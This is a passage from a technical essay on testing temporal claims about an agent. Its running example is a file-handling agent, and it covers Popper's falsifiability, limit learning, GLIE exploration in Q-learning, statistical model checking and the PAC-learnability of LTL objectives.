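Popper (1959) describes this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. No observation can contradict the statement "There are white ravens", because we cannot search the whole world to make sure that no white raven exists, has existed or ever will. But one white raven would verify it. "All ravens are black" can be refuted by a single raven of another colour but never verified, and Popper calls both statements *unilaterally decidable*. "The agent eventually deletes a file" is also a statement of existence, in this case of a step at which the agent deletes a file, so a finite run can verify it but not refute it.

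Popper took falsifiability as the mark of empirical science, so he classed pure statements of existence as non-empirical, or "metaphysical". That label seems harsh for a claim that one deletion would prove. Popper grants that the logic is symmetrical and that the asymmetry comes from his criterion.

He also restricts the verdict to *isolated* statements of existence, because a statement that something exists can add to what observations can refute when it is part of a theory. Chemists searched in vain for element 72, now called hafnium, until Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties. The colleague could likewise strengthen her position by saying that the agent will delete something because the disk will fill up, and the agent always deletes a file at the next step when the disk is full. A log in which the disk fills up and no deletion follows at the next step would refute that explanation,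 but not the claim that the agent eventually deletes something.

Popper also discusses a version of "infinitely often" that he derives from probability. He argues that if a coin has some chance of landing heads and some chance of landing tails, both results will occur "over and over again", so that after any toss there is a later head and a later tail. He finds statements of this form neither falsifiable nor verifiable, though observers can verify more and more of their instances. In a later footnote he attributes this to the unbounded "there is", since the next tail may come after any number of tosses. "Every head is followed immediately by a tail" has the same grammatical form, but two heads in a row would refute it.

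### Verdicts that may change

A monitor cannot retract a verdict of "true" or "false", so it often gives no verdict. The philosopher Kevin Kelly, building on work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s, studied methods that answer after every step and may change their answer later. Such a method *settles* a question in the limit if, on every run, it changes its answer only finitely often and its last answer is right. It need not indicate when it has reached that last answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

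The colleague's original claim is easy to settle in this sense. The method outputs "false" until the log contains all four actions, and "true" from then on. It changes its output at most once, and its final output is correct on every run. At step 10,000 of the tester's log it outputs "false", which is a guess, not a refutation. The encyclopedia contrasts this bold method with a skeptical one that never goes beyond what the evidence entails. A skeptical method, such as a monitor, is never wrong, but it never outputs an answer if the agent never deletes anything.

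No method can settle whether the agent deletes infinitely often, even if it may revise its answer as the run continues. Suppose a method always settled on the right answer eventually. The agent could read until the method answers "no", then delete, at least once, until it answers "yes", and repeat this cycle forever. Each answer must come eventually, because "no" would be right if the agent kept reading forever and "yes" would be right if it kept deleting forever. The resulting run contains infinitely many deletions, but the method never stops changing its answer.

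Kelly proved a theorem about when a method can settle which of several rival hypotheses is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, for a finite or countable list of hypotheses, such a method exists if and only if each hypothesis is a finite or countable disjunction of claims that some finite run refutes whenever they are false, which the previous section called safety properties. "Infinitely many deletions" does not have this form, but "only finitely many deletions" does, because it is equivalent to "no deletions, or at most one, or at most two" and so on.

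A method can still converge to the correct answer in one of the two cases by answering "yes" at each step where the agent deletes a file and "no" at every other step. If the deletions stop, it correctly answers "no" from then on. If they never stop, it answers "yes" infinitely often but may keep returning to "no". *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) calls a hypothesis *verifiable in the limit* if some method converges to it exactly when it is true. By this definition, "only finitely many deletions" is verifiable in the limit, but "infinitely many deletions" is not.

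The provisional verdicts that Bauer and colleagues proposed for monitors behave in much the same way. Amjad and colleagues object that these verdicts can be arbitrary. If a light flashes on and off forever, the provisional verdict on "the light is on infinitely often" depends only on whether the light was on when the observer stopped looking.

For the claim about texts and for weak fairness, a method can likewise be guaranteed to settle on the correct answer in only one case, either when the claim is true or when it is false. For texts, the method outputs "yes" whenever the gap-free count rises and "no" otherwise, so it settles permanently on "no" if and only if the agent misses a text.

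No method can converge to "yes" on exactly the runs that satisfy strong fairness, or to "no" on exactly the runs that violate it. If deletion is always available, strong fairness requires the agent to delete infinitely often, which rules out the first kind of method. If the agent never deletes anything, strong fairness requires that deletion be available only finitely often, which rules out the second.

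All of this assumes that the agent might do anything at all, but background knowledge can make a hard question answerable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ornithologist knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite sample refutes either hypothesis, yet she can eventually settle on the right one by changing her answer whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other color. Similarly, suppose the tester knows that the agent will end up either deleting at every step or never deleting again. The tester can then eventually settle on the right answer about whether it deletes infinitely often by basing each answer on the agent's latest action.

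## An agent certain to explore that may show nothing in a long test

Researchers have proved that some learning agents will, with probability one, keep taking every action forever. Knowing this is not enough to interpret a finite test, because such an agent can easily go a million steps without taking one of its actions, and the average wait for that action can be infinite.

### Why Q-learning needs endless trials

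In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward it can expect in the long run if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterward. Each step changes only one estimate, the one for the action just taken. If the agent received reward r and is now in state s′, the new estimate is

(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, b)).

The maximum is over all actions b. The number γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves.

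Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that these estimates converge to the true values with probability one. Their most important condition is that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often. They add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition.

Nanda and Chen show why with a simple case in which every reward is 1 and later rewards don't count, so every true value is 1. Suppose the estimate for deleting a file starts at 0, and the learning rate is 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, and so on. After nine tries the estimate is 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 if the agent never tries again. When rewards vary, a few unlucky tries can leave a good action with a low estimate, and an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate may never return to it.

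The theorem also requires the learning rates for each action in each state to add up to infinity and their squares to have a finite sum. The first requirement lets an estimate recover from any bad start, and the second makes the effect of noise shrink over time. No rate exceeds 1, so the rates from finitely many tries cannot add up to infinity.

### Greedy in the limit with infinite exploration

An agent that picks actions at random forever meets the condition, but it never uses what it has learned. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, looked for policies that explore forever and still end up acting well. They call a policy GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", if it meets two conditions:

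1. In every state that the agent visits infinitely often, it takes each action infinitely often.
2. In the limit, with probability one, the agent picks the action with the highest estimate.

The first condition is strong fairness again. The second is needed for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning in which the agent learns the value of what it will actually do next, including exploratory moves, because those estimates can reach the optimal values only if the exploratory moves fade away. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still gives GLIE as the condition for convergence, and work on safe interruptibility (keeping agents from learning to avoid interruption) has adapted it.

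The probability of exploring must therefore approach zero, but the agent must never stop exploring. An agent can do this by exploring with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1. When it explores, it picks at random among all its actions. Otherwise, it picks the action with the highest estimate.

### Why deletions recur forever

Suppose that c = 0.5 and that the file-handling agent, which has four actions, always rates some other action above deleting. Suppose also that it is in the same state at every step, so every step is a visit to that state. It then deletes a file only if it explores and draws "delete" at random, which at visit n has probability 0.5/n × 1/4 = 1/(8n).

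These probabilities add up to infinity. In the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, the terms from 1/(k+1) to 1/(2k) come to at least 1/2, so each doubling of the number of visits adds at least another half. What follows from such sums is the subject of the two Borel–Cantelli lemmas, which Arthan and Oliva (2020), in *On the Borel-Cantelli Lemmas, the Erdős-Rényi Theorem, and the Kochen-Stone Theorem*, state in essentially this form:

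- If the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen.
- If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability one infinitely many of them happen.

To prove the second lemma, let pᵢ be the probability of event i. The chance that none of the events from n to m happens is the product of the terms 1 − pᵢ. Since 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, this product is at most e raised to the power −(pₙ + … + pₘ), which shrinks to zero as m grows. This holds for every n, so with probability 1 infinitely many of the events happen.

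The draws of "delete" are independent here because deletion never becomes the favored action. Usually, an exploratory move changes the agent's estimates and therefore its later choices. Singh and colleagues therefore use an extended lemma, which adds up the probability of each event given everything before it, to prove that c/n exploration is GLIE in any finite environment where the agent can get from every state to every other.

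### What the tester sees

The chance that the agent deletes nothing after visit k and up to visit N is

(1 − 1/(8(k+1))) × … × (1 − 1/(8N)) ≈ (k/N)^0.125.

If the tester starts recording after visit 1,000 and stops at visit 1,000,000, the chance of seeing no deletion is (1/1000)^0.125, or about 42%. For a 95% chance of seeing a deletion, the tester has to record until visit N, where (1000/N)^0.125 = 0.05. This gives N = 1,000 × 20⁸, or about 2.6 × 10¹³, which takes roughly 800 years at a thousand visits a second.

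Recording from the first visit makes a test more likely to catch a deletion, because the agent explores most at the beginning. Even then, the chance of no deletion is about 29% in the first 10,000 visits and 16% in the first million, although the colleague's claim is true of this agent with probability one. A test needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ visits to have a 95% chance of recording a deletion.

The further wait for an even chance of seeing a deletion also grows as the test goes on. After visit k, the agent has an even chance of deleting something by visit 256k. From visit 1,000, a tester would have to continue to visit 256,000 for that chance, and from visit 1,000,000, to visit 256 million.

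The *average* wait is infinite. It equals the sum, over all N, of the chance that the wait is longer than N, and these chances shrink only like 1/N^0.125, too slowly for the sum to be finite. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) makes the same distinction for programs that use chance, between finishing with probability one and finishing in a finite average time. For example, Katoen's walker with p = 1/2 reaches 0 with probability one, but its average time to get there is infinite.

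### Exploration that fades too fast

Suppose the agent instead explores with probability 0.5/n² at visit n. It then chooses "delete" with probability 1/(8n²), so a deletion remains possible at every visit. But these probabilities add up to only about 0.21, so by the first lemma the deletions eventually stop with probability one. The agent has about an 81% chance of never deleting anything. After visit 1,000, the chance that it will ever delete anything is about 1 in 8,000.

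Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration*, warn of this in a method that learns from whole episodes. The usual condition is that each episode has some chance of starting with any given action in any given state. If the chance for a particular state and action is 1/4 in the first episode, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, there is a 50% chance that no episode ever starts with that action in that state.

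*Learning to Charge More* (2025), on firms that set prices by Q-learning, proves that if the exploration probabilities have a finite sum, exploration ends at a finite time with probability one. This time is not a stopping time, meaning that an observer can't always tell from the history up to that moment that the last exploratory move has happened.

A positive probability of exploring at every step does not guarantee that an agent explores infinitely often. *BlinkBud* (2025), which describes an earbud that detects hazards behind its wearer, lets exploration fade as ε₀/(1 + ηt), where t is time and ε₀ and η are constants. It argues that the agent explores infinitely often because this probability is never zero, but the same is true of 0.5/n², which has a finite sum. The *BlinkBud* schedule does have an infinite sum, so the conclusion may well be true of that system. But t counts all steps,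 not visits to one state. If a state can only be reached by two exploratory moves in a row, the chance of that at time t is on the order of 1/t², and the agent gets there only finitely often.

### An agent that copies another until the test ends

Suppose a second agent behaves exactly like the 0.5/n agent up to visit 1,000,000 and never deletes anything after that. The original deletes infinitely often with probability one, which the second agent cannot do. But both agents have the same probability of producing any given log of up to a million visits.

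Statistical tests can't distinguish the copy from the original, because their test logs have the same distribution. A rule that correctly rejects "deletes infinitely often" for the copy in 90% of tests will also wrongly reject it for the original in 90% of tests. Repeating the test a thousand times doesn't help, since a thousand logs from the copy are distributed just like a thousand from the original.

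A longer test could in principle separate these two agents, but doubling its length would help little. The original has a 92% chance of deleting nothing in its second million visits, so the logs would probably still look alike. The doubled test also could not distinguish the original from another copy that stops deleting at visit 2,000,000.

Engineers often switch exploration off when training ends, so an agent that they tested only during training does in practice just what the copying agent does.

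### Probability one gives no rate

The figures for the 0.5/n agent were all calculated from its schedule. A tester who knew only that deletions recur forever with probability one could not have calculated any of them.

Arthan and Oliva make this precise with a quantitative version of the second lemma. It requires a *rate of divergence*, a function ω(N) that gives a visit by which the probabilities add up to at least N. The probability that at least one event happens by visit ω(N) is then at least 1 − e⁻ᴺ. For the 0.5/n agent, the probabilities add up to 3 by about visit 1.5 × 10¹⁰, so there is at least a 95% chance that the agent has deleted something by then. That visit is close to the exact figure of 1.3 × 10¹⁰. The ordinary lemma requires only that the sum be infinite, so it cannot give such a visit.

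An agent that explores more slowly, with probabilities 0.5/(n ln n), is still GLIE because these probabilities also have an infinite sum. The table compares five schedules for a tester who starts recording after visit 1,000.

| Chance of exploring at visit n | Deletes infinitely often with probability one? | Chance of no deletion up to visit 1,000,000 | Visit by which a deletion is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
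| 0.5 | yes | practically zero | 1,023 |
| 0.5/n | yes | 42% | 2.6 × 10¹³ |
| 0.5/(n ln n) | yes | 92% | a number with 77 billion digits |
| 0.5/n² | no | 99.99% | none |
| 0.5/n up to visit 1,000,000, then 0 | no | 42% | none |

The wait is even longer when an action takes more than one exploratory move. Suppose that choosing "delete" only opens a dialog with two buttons, and that the agent prefers "cancel" but explores with probability 0.5/m the mth time it sees the dialog. By the theorem of Singh and colleagues, it will confirm infinitely many deletions with probability one. But it takes about 3 × 10³⁴ visits for the agent to open ten dialogs on average, and after ten dialogs there is still a 45% chance that it has never confirmed a deletion.

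*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) raised this complaint about the guarantees for Q-learning and GLIE policies, which put no limit on the number of actions or the computing time an agent needs. Researchers have since proved such limits, but only by assuming something about how fast the agent explores. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) bounds the number of steps for an agent with a fixed policy. One of its bounds is proportional to the *cover time*, the time the agent takes to try every action in every state at least once, which the tester doesn't know. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) allows exploration to fade, but its results depend on how fast it fades.

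### Exploring at a constant rate

A designer can keep exploration from fading. If the agent explores with probability 0.1 at every visit, it deletes a file with probability at least 0.025 each time. A deletion within 119 visits is 95% likely, and the chance of none in 10,000 visits is about 10⁻¹¹⁰. Oliviers and Vinnicombe adopt this kind of remedy by requiring a fixed minimum probability for every starting state and action.

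The objection is correct for an agent like this one, provided the tester knows that the rate is 0.025. Knowing only that the rate is constant is not enough, because deletions would also recur forever at a constant rate of one in a trillion, and a test of 10,000 steps would almost certainly show none. The tester also can't use the log to rule out a copy of the agent that stops exploring when the test ends.

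Even an agent that explores at a constant rate can take a very long time to reach some states. *Efficient Exploration*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example with states numbered 0 to N, in which one action moves the agent up by one and the other sends it back to 0. If the agent moves up only when it explores, with probability ε each time, it needs (1/ε)ᴺ attempts on average to reach the top. With ε = 0.1 and N = 10, that is ten billion attempts. If the agent can delete files only in the top state, a long test will probably show no deletion even though the rate of exploration never falls. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* points out that some environments contain a group of states that traps an exploring agent forever, so an agent in such an environment may never reach the state where it can delete files.

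Designers also have a reason to let exploration fade. An agent that explores with probability 0.1 keeps deleting about 250 files in every 10,000 steps, no matter how bad it has learned deletion to be. Nanda and Chen find that a low constant rate makes learning slow, while a high one keeps the agent's performance permanently below the best possible. Singh and colleagues (2000) describe a robot learning in a dangerous environment, where some exploratory actions end badly. The more harm an action can do, the less anyone will want the agent to keep trying it at a constant rate, so exploration may well fade for the actions that testers most want to see.

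## What must be known before an action's absence counts as evidence

Whether 10,000 steps without a deletion count against the colleague's claim depends on what the tester knows apart from the log. A tester who knows enough about the system can refute the claim outright or reject it with a known risk of error.

### A deterministic agent that repeats a configuration

Suppose the file-handling agent and everything it interacts with are deterministic. A *configuration* is a complete description of both at one step, including the files, the user's input, the agent's memory and anything else that affects what happens next. Each configuration then determines the agent's action and the next configuration. Let c₁, c₂, c₃, … be the configurations at successive steps, and suppose only n different configurations are possible.

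At least two of the first n + 1 configurations must be the same, say cᵢ and cⱼ with i < j. Whatever followed cᵢ must also follow cⱼ, so the agent repeats steps i to j − 1 forever. Every action it will ever take therefore occurs before step j. If it hasn't deleted anything by then, it never will, and the colleague's claim is false.

A repetition also settles claims that no log alone can settle, such as whether the agent deletes infinitely often. It does if the repeated steps include a deletion, and it deletes only finitely many times if all its deletions come before step i.

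A tester who can see the configurations doesn't need to know n, because a repeated configuration is conclusive whenever it occurs. A tester who knows n but can't see the configurations can run the agent for n steps. By then the agent has passed through every configuration it will ever reach, so if it hasn't deleted anything yet, it will never delete anything.

The number of possible configurations, n, is usually enormous because each bit of memory doubles it. Forty bits, or five bytes, give about 1.1 × 10¹² configurations, and an agent running at a thousand steps a second would need about 35 years to take that many steps. If the agent counts its steps, no configuration can recur until the counter overflows. If it adds a line to a file at every step and the file can grow without limit, no configuration ever recurs.

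The tester can also wrongly conclude that the agent has returned to an earlier configuration. The files and the user's message may be the same as before while a hidden counter, set to trigger a deletion at step 20,000, has advanced. If the agent chooses at random, even a real repetition doesn't rule out a new action, because the agent may read a file the first time it reaches a configuration and delete one the second time.

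### A minimum probability at every step

For an agent that chooses at random, the colleague could make a stronger claim: at every step, whatever has happened before, the agent deletes a file with probability at least p. The chance that it gets through one step without a deletion is then at most 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through N steps is at most (1 − p)ᴺ. The tester can choose an acceptable risk of error α, run the agent for N steps with

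(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ α, or equivalently N ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p),

and reject the claim if there is no deletion. If the claim is true, the tester wrongly rejects it with probability at most α.

For α = 0.05, this takes 299 steps if p is 0.01, 2,995 if p is 0.001, and 2,995,731 if p is one in a million. The number is close to 3/p when p is small.

The tester has then rejected only the claim that the agent deletes with probability at least p at every step. The agent may still delete with a tenth of that probability at every step, and it would then delete infinitely often with probability one. With a log of 10,000 steps, the tester can reject every p above about 0.0003, but the colleague can always name a smaller one. If she names one in a million, the agent had up to a 99% chance of producing a log with no deletions. Her original claim doesn't specify a p, and it can be true even of an agent whose exploration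 fades, so that its probability of deleting has no positive lower bound.

To conclude that the agent never deletes anything, the tester needs to know that the agent either deletes with probability at least p at every step or never deletes. For example, the tester may know from the code that a setting turns random deletions on or off, but not know which way it is set. If the agent runs long enough without deleting anything, the tester can reject "on" and conclude that the setting is "off".

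Even then, the probability that this conclusion is wrong depends on how likely the tester thought each setting was before the test, so it is not the same as α. Suppose that p is 0.01 when the setting is on, and that the agent deletes nothing in 299 steps. If the tester began by thinking on and off equally likely, the setting is now about 95% likely to be off. If the tester began 99% sure that it was on, it is still only about 17% likely to be off.

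The count should include only steps at which the agent could have deleted something. If the agent has permission to delete at one step in ten, the tester needs 2,990 steps to collect 299 that count.

The tester must also decide in advance which steps to count. An agent that deletes with probability 0.01 at every step will, with probability one, eventually go 299 steps in a row without a deletion. On average, the agent completes its first such stretch after about 1,919 steps. A tester who keeps watching until such a stretch occurs, and counts only those steps, is therefore certain to reject a true claim.

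### A minimum probability for every transition

*Statistical model checking* means running a probabilistic system many times and drawing statistical conclusions about its properties. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) compares the information that different methods require. For a property with a time limit, such as "deletes within 1,000 steps", the tester needs only the system's runs. For properties without a time limit, every method with statistical guarantees also requires other information about the system.

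*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a coin. If a coin has even a very small chance of landing heads, it eventually will with probability one, but no finite run of tails can distinguish it from a coin that can never land heads. Such a run therefore guarantees nothing about whether the coin will eventually land heads, unless the tester knows which outcomes are possible or how improbable a possible outcome can be.

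Many methods therefore assume that every possible transition has at least a known probability, p_min. Each transition is then either impossible or reasonably likely, like the deletions under the on–off setting. Daca and colleagues consider this a light assumption in many realistic cases. In models of chemical reactions, for example, people typically know bounds on the rates.

We can model the agent and its surroundings as one system that moves at random among finitely many states, with fixed probabilities, where each state records the agent's latest action. With probability one, the system eventually enters a set of states it can't leave and visits each of them infinitely often. If no state in that set records a deletion, the agent will never delete anything once the system has entered it.

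The tester has to recognize such a set. Suppose the system has been moving between two states, t and u, for a long time. If either state had an exit, the system would take it with probability at least p_min on each visit to that state, so the chance of not taking it in k visits is at most (1 − p_min)ᵏ. This is the calculation from the on–off setting, with an exit in place of a deletion. For p_min = 0.01, Daca and colleagues find that about 500 visits to each state give 99% confidence that there is no exit.

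A run may seem stuck in many sets of states before it reaches one that it can't leave. The algorithm therefore requires more visits each time a new candidate set appears, so that the risk of error is at most δ/2 for the first candidate, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on, which adds up to no more than δ. It doesn't need the number of states as input.

If the system seems stuck among states without a deletion, and there have been enough visits, the tester can therefore reject "eventually deletes" itself as well as a particular p, with a known risk of error.

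The tester needs far more steps if the length of the test has to be fixed in advance, from p_min and the number of states |S| alone. The only way to a deletion may lead through every state in turn, and the chance of taking it may be as low as p_min multiplied by itself |S| times. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, define the *ε-recurrence time* as the smallest number of steps T within which the system, with probability at least 1 − ε, visits every state of some inescapable set twice. This is the probabilistic counterpart of waiting for a repeated configuration. They prove that

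T ≤ 2|S| ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

With ten states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 7.4 × 10¹¹ steps, or 23 years at a thousand steps a second. With twenty states it is about 1.5 × 10²² steps, or 470 billion years. Many systems settle much sooner, but a tester who knows only these numbers can't tell whether the system being tested is one of them.

The problem is harder if the tester wants to know about every policy an agent might follow. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, estimate the highest probability with which any policy reaches a given goal, with no time limit. Their algorithm for unknown environments needs a lower bound on the transition probabilities (p_min), upper limits on the numbers of states and actions, and a way to look up the actions available in each state. *Learning Algorithms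 for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which takes the same approach, still requires p_min.

The guarantee in the 2014 paper is correct but useless in practice. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) calculate that for a standard test model with 272 states, the algorithm needs about 10³³⁸ steps before it first updates an estimate. Even at one step per nanosecond, this would take far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 10²⁶ nanoseconds.

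Their own algorithm counts the transitions it observes and can stop at any time with an interval for the probability. In a small example where the older method needs over a billion steps before its first update, theirs can improve an estimate after five samples. They ran it for 30 minutes on each of 16 problems, with two levels of knowledge:

| What the algorithm knew | Problems with an interval narrower than 0.1 | Problems with an interval from 0 to 1 |
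|---|---|---|
| p_min only | 6 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| p_min and the number of possible next states for each action | 16 of 16 | none |

An interval from 0 to 1 contains no information, so p_min alone was not enough to learn anything about those five problems in half an hour. If the algorithm is also given the number of possible next states, it can stop looking for undiscovered ones once it has found them all.

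Kueffner and colleagues object that most algorithms of this kind resemble the tester who waits for 299 steps without a deletion, because they recalculate a confidence interval until it is narrow enough and then report it as if they had calculated only one. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, in some cases, an endless series of standard intervals with a small enough fixed risk of error will, with probability one, include an interval that misses the true value. They instead use sequences of intervals that, with high probability, are all correct. Their tool also needs, on average, a fiftieth of the samples of the previous best.

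They list Perez and colleagues' algorithm among those with a flawed proof. But that algorithm fixes in advance how many samples it will use for each action in each state, which seems to avoid the problem.

A more serious limitation is that all these methods, including the newest, require the tester to see exactly which state the system is in. Kueffner and colleagues note that none of them applies to a system that reveals only the available actions and whether it has reached the goal. The tester's log would therefore have to include the agent's internal memory, if that memory affects what the agent does next.

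### Neither "eventually" nor "never" can be learned without assumptions

The tester wants to know what an existing agent will do, while a designer may want an agent to learn a policy that makes a statement in temporal logic true, such as "eventually deletes" or "never deletes". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that this learning problem has the same difficulty.

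A statement is called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learnable if a single algorithm can, in every environment, return with probability at least 1 − δ a policy whose chance of making the statement true is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples the algorithm needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

They prove that a statement is learnable if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning some fixed number of steps always decides it. Amjad and colleagues call these statements strongly monitorable. "Eventually deletes", "never deletes" and "deletes infinitely often" are not strongly monitorable, so they are not learnable.

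The proof uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. In the file-handling example, suppose a learner wants a file to be deleted eventually and can issue either of two commands, A and B. Usually a command does nothing. In the first environment, A deletes the file with probability p, and B permanently removes the permission to delete with the same probability. In the second environment, the effects of A and B are swapped.

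In either environment, the best policy is to keep issuing the right command, which deletes the file with probability one. But whichever command finally has an effect is right in one environment and wrong in the other. A policy's chances of success in the two environments therefore add up to one, so they can't both exceed 50%.

The chance that N trials all do nothing is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. If that happens, the learner has no information about which environment it is in, and in at least one of them it fails to find a near-optimal policy with probability at least 1/2. Its overall chance of failure there is at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2. For this to be at most δ, the number of trials must satisfy

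N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

This is the tester's formula with 2δ in place of α. For δ = 0.05, the learner needs at least 22 trials if p is 0.1, 230 if p is 0.01, 2,302 if p is 0.001 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The environments have three states and two actions whatever the value of p, so a limit on trials that depended only on ε, δ and those two numbers would have to work for every p, which no limit can do.

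"Never" objectives fail too, even though a single deletion refutes "never deletes". A learner has to find a policy that will never lead to a deletion, and no finite run can confirm that. Perez and colleagues give an example, adapted from earlier work by Alur and others, in which the objective is to stay in one state forever. One action always keeps the agent there, while the other leaves with probability p.

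For the file-handling agent, the two actions could be two programs for reading files, one of which mistakenly deletes the file once in a thousand reads on average. After 1,000 reads with the faulty program, there is a 37% chance that it has not deleted any files. If the learner then decides to use that program forever, the program will eventually delete a file with probability one, whereas the other program never would. The learner's estimate of the deletion probability was off by only 0.001, but over an endless run the resulting policy is as bad as possible.

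Yang and colleagues extend the proof to every statement that isn't finitary. They show that each such statement has a run that ends in an endless loop, and that replacing the rest of the loop with a suitable ending, after any number of repetitions, would change whether the run satisfies the statement. Reading forever is such a run for both "eventually deletes" and "never deletes". It violates the first and satisfies the second, but a deletion after any number of reads would reverse both results. They then build environments around such runs to reduce every case to the one with the two commands.

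They also tested several existing learning algorithms. In one experiment, they used the two environments above with an "eventually" objective, five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001, and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they ran the algorithm repeatedly and recorded how often it found a policy within 0.1 of the best. For every p, this proportion rose from near 0 to near 1 as the sample grew, but smaller values of p required larger samples. Someone who doesn't know p therefore can't tell whether a given sample is large enough. The theorem covers every possible algorithm, so the experiments only illustrate this.

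The theorem is about the worst case over all environments, so it doesn't show that "eventually" is hard to learn in any particular one. A designer who knows that each command takes effect at least once in a hundred attempts can rule out the environments in which p is tiny. As with the tester's log, the difficulty comes from not knowing how rare an event can be.

### Guarantees under stated assumptions

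Perez and colleagues responded to the theorem by letting the number of samples depend on one more quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. Given T, their algorithm learns any objective expressible in temporal logic, and the number of samples it needs is polynomial in T and the usual quantities. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because T grows without limit as p shrinks.

In their demonstration, an agent on a small grid has to keep visiting two places forever without falling into a trap. There are 12 states and four actions, and T is only 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula gives about 71 million samples of each action in each state. The algorithm ran for about 40 minutes, and every policy they saw it return was optimal. They suspect that the formula gives far more samples than necessary. The designer still has to learn T, or a bound on it, from a source other than the samples.

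Another option is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective that scores each run is learnable if it is *uniformly continuous*. This means that for every ε > 0, there is an H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The paper's definition of learnability drops the polynomial limit but still requires a number of samples that doesn't depend on the unknown probabilities.

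A statement in temporal logic scores 1 if true of a run and 0 if false. Two such scores are close only if they are equal, so the condition holds only for finitary statements. Discounted objectives meet it much more easily. Suppose a run scores 0.99ᵗ if its first deletion comes at step t, and 0 if it never contains a deletion. Two runs that agree for 459 steps then have scores within 0.01 of each other, whatever happens afterward.

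The 2023 paper shows that three objectives from earlier work are learnable for this reason, including a version of temporal logic in which each "eventually" or "always" expires after a random time. But these objectives no longer express "eventually" in the colleague's sense. Under the discounted score, an agent that first deletes a file at step 10,000 gets about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, practically the same as one that never deletes anything.

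## Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

Suppose the colleague adds a deadline and claims that every window of k consecutive steps contains every action. If ○ means "at the next step", her new claim is

□(a ∨ ○a ∨ ○○a ∨ … ∨ ○ᵏ⁻¹a) for every action a.

This is a safety property. A run violates it if some window of k steps lacks an action, and once that window has ended, nothing the agent does later can add the missing action to it. If k is 5, for example, this finite run refutes the claim:

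read, write, ask, delete, read, write, ask, read, write

Steps 5 to 9 contain no deletion. The tester's log of 10,000 steps without a deletion refutes the claim for every k up to 10,000.

Passing a test doesn't confirm the deadline version, because the agent can meet the deadline in every window so far and miss it in the next one. A failed test refutes only the deadline version. The nine-step run above refutes it for k = 5, but the run contains all four actions, so it confirms the colleague's original claim.

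If the deadline is in seconds instead of steps, the tester also has to assume that time keeps passing. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes that a response within a certain amount of time has many characteristics of safety, and he defines safety relative to conditions such as the progress of time. Suppose the agent must delete a file within an hour, but its steps keep getting so much shorter that infinitely many fit into the first 59 minutes. If it never deletes the file, it violates the requirement, yet at every step it still had time left. Such runs can't happen on a real clock, so every violation shows up after finitely many steps.

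### A bound without a number

The colleague may be sure that there is a deadline without knowing what it is. *Finitary Fairness* (Alur and Henzinger, 1998) studies this kind of claim for schedulers. It calls a schedule of two processes *k-bounded* if neither process runs more than k times in a row, so every window of k + 1 steps contains both. *Finitary fairness* requires the schedule to be k-bounded for some k, but doesn't give the value. For the file-handling agent, the claim becomes that, for some k, every window of k steps contains every action.

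The claim that there is some k for which every window of k steps contains every action is again a liveness property. After any finite run of n steps, the agent could repeat read, write, ask and delete in that order forever. A window of n + 4 steps includes at most n steps of the original run, so it includes at least four consecutive steps of the rotation, which contain every action. The continued run therefore satisfies the claim with k = n + 4, or k = 10,004 for the tester's log. A finite run can refute a particular k, but the colleague can always choose a larger one, so no finite run refutes the claim itself.

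The claim is still stronger than "each action infinitely often". Alur and Henzinger give this schedule of two processes, l and r:

l r l l r l l l r l l l l r …

Both processes run infinitely often, so the schedule is fair. But each stretch of l is one step longer than the last, so the stretches eventually exceed any fixed k.

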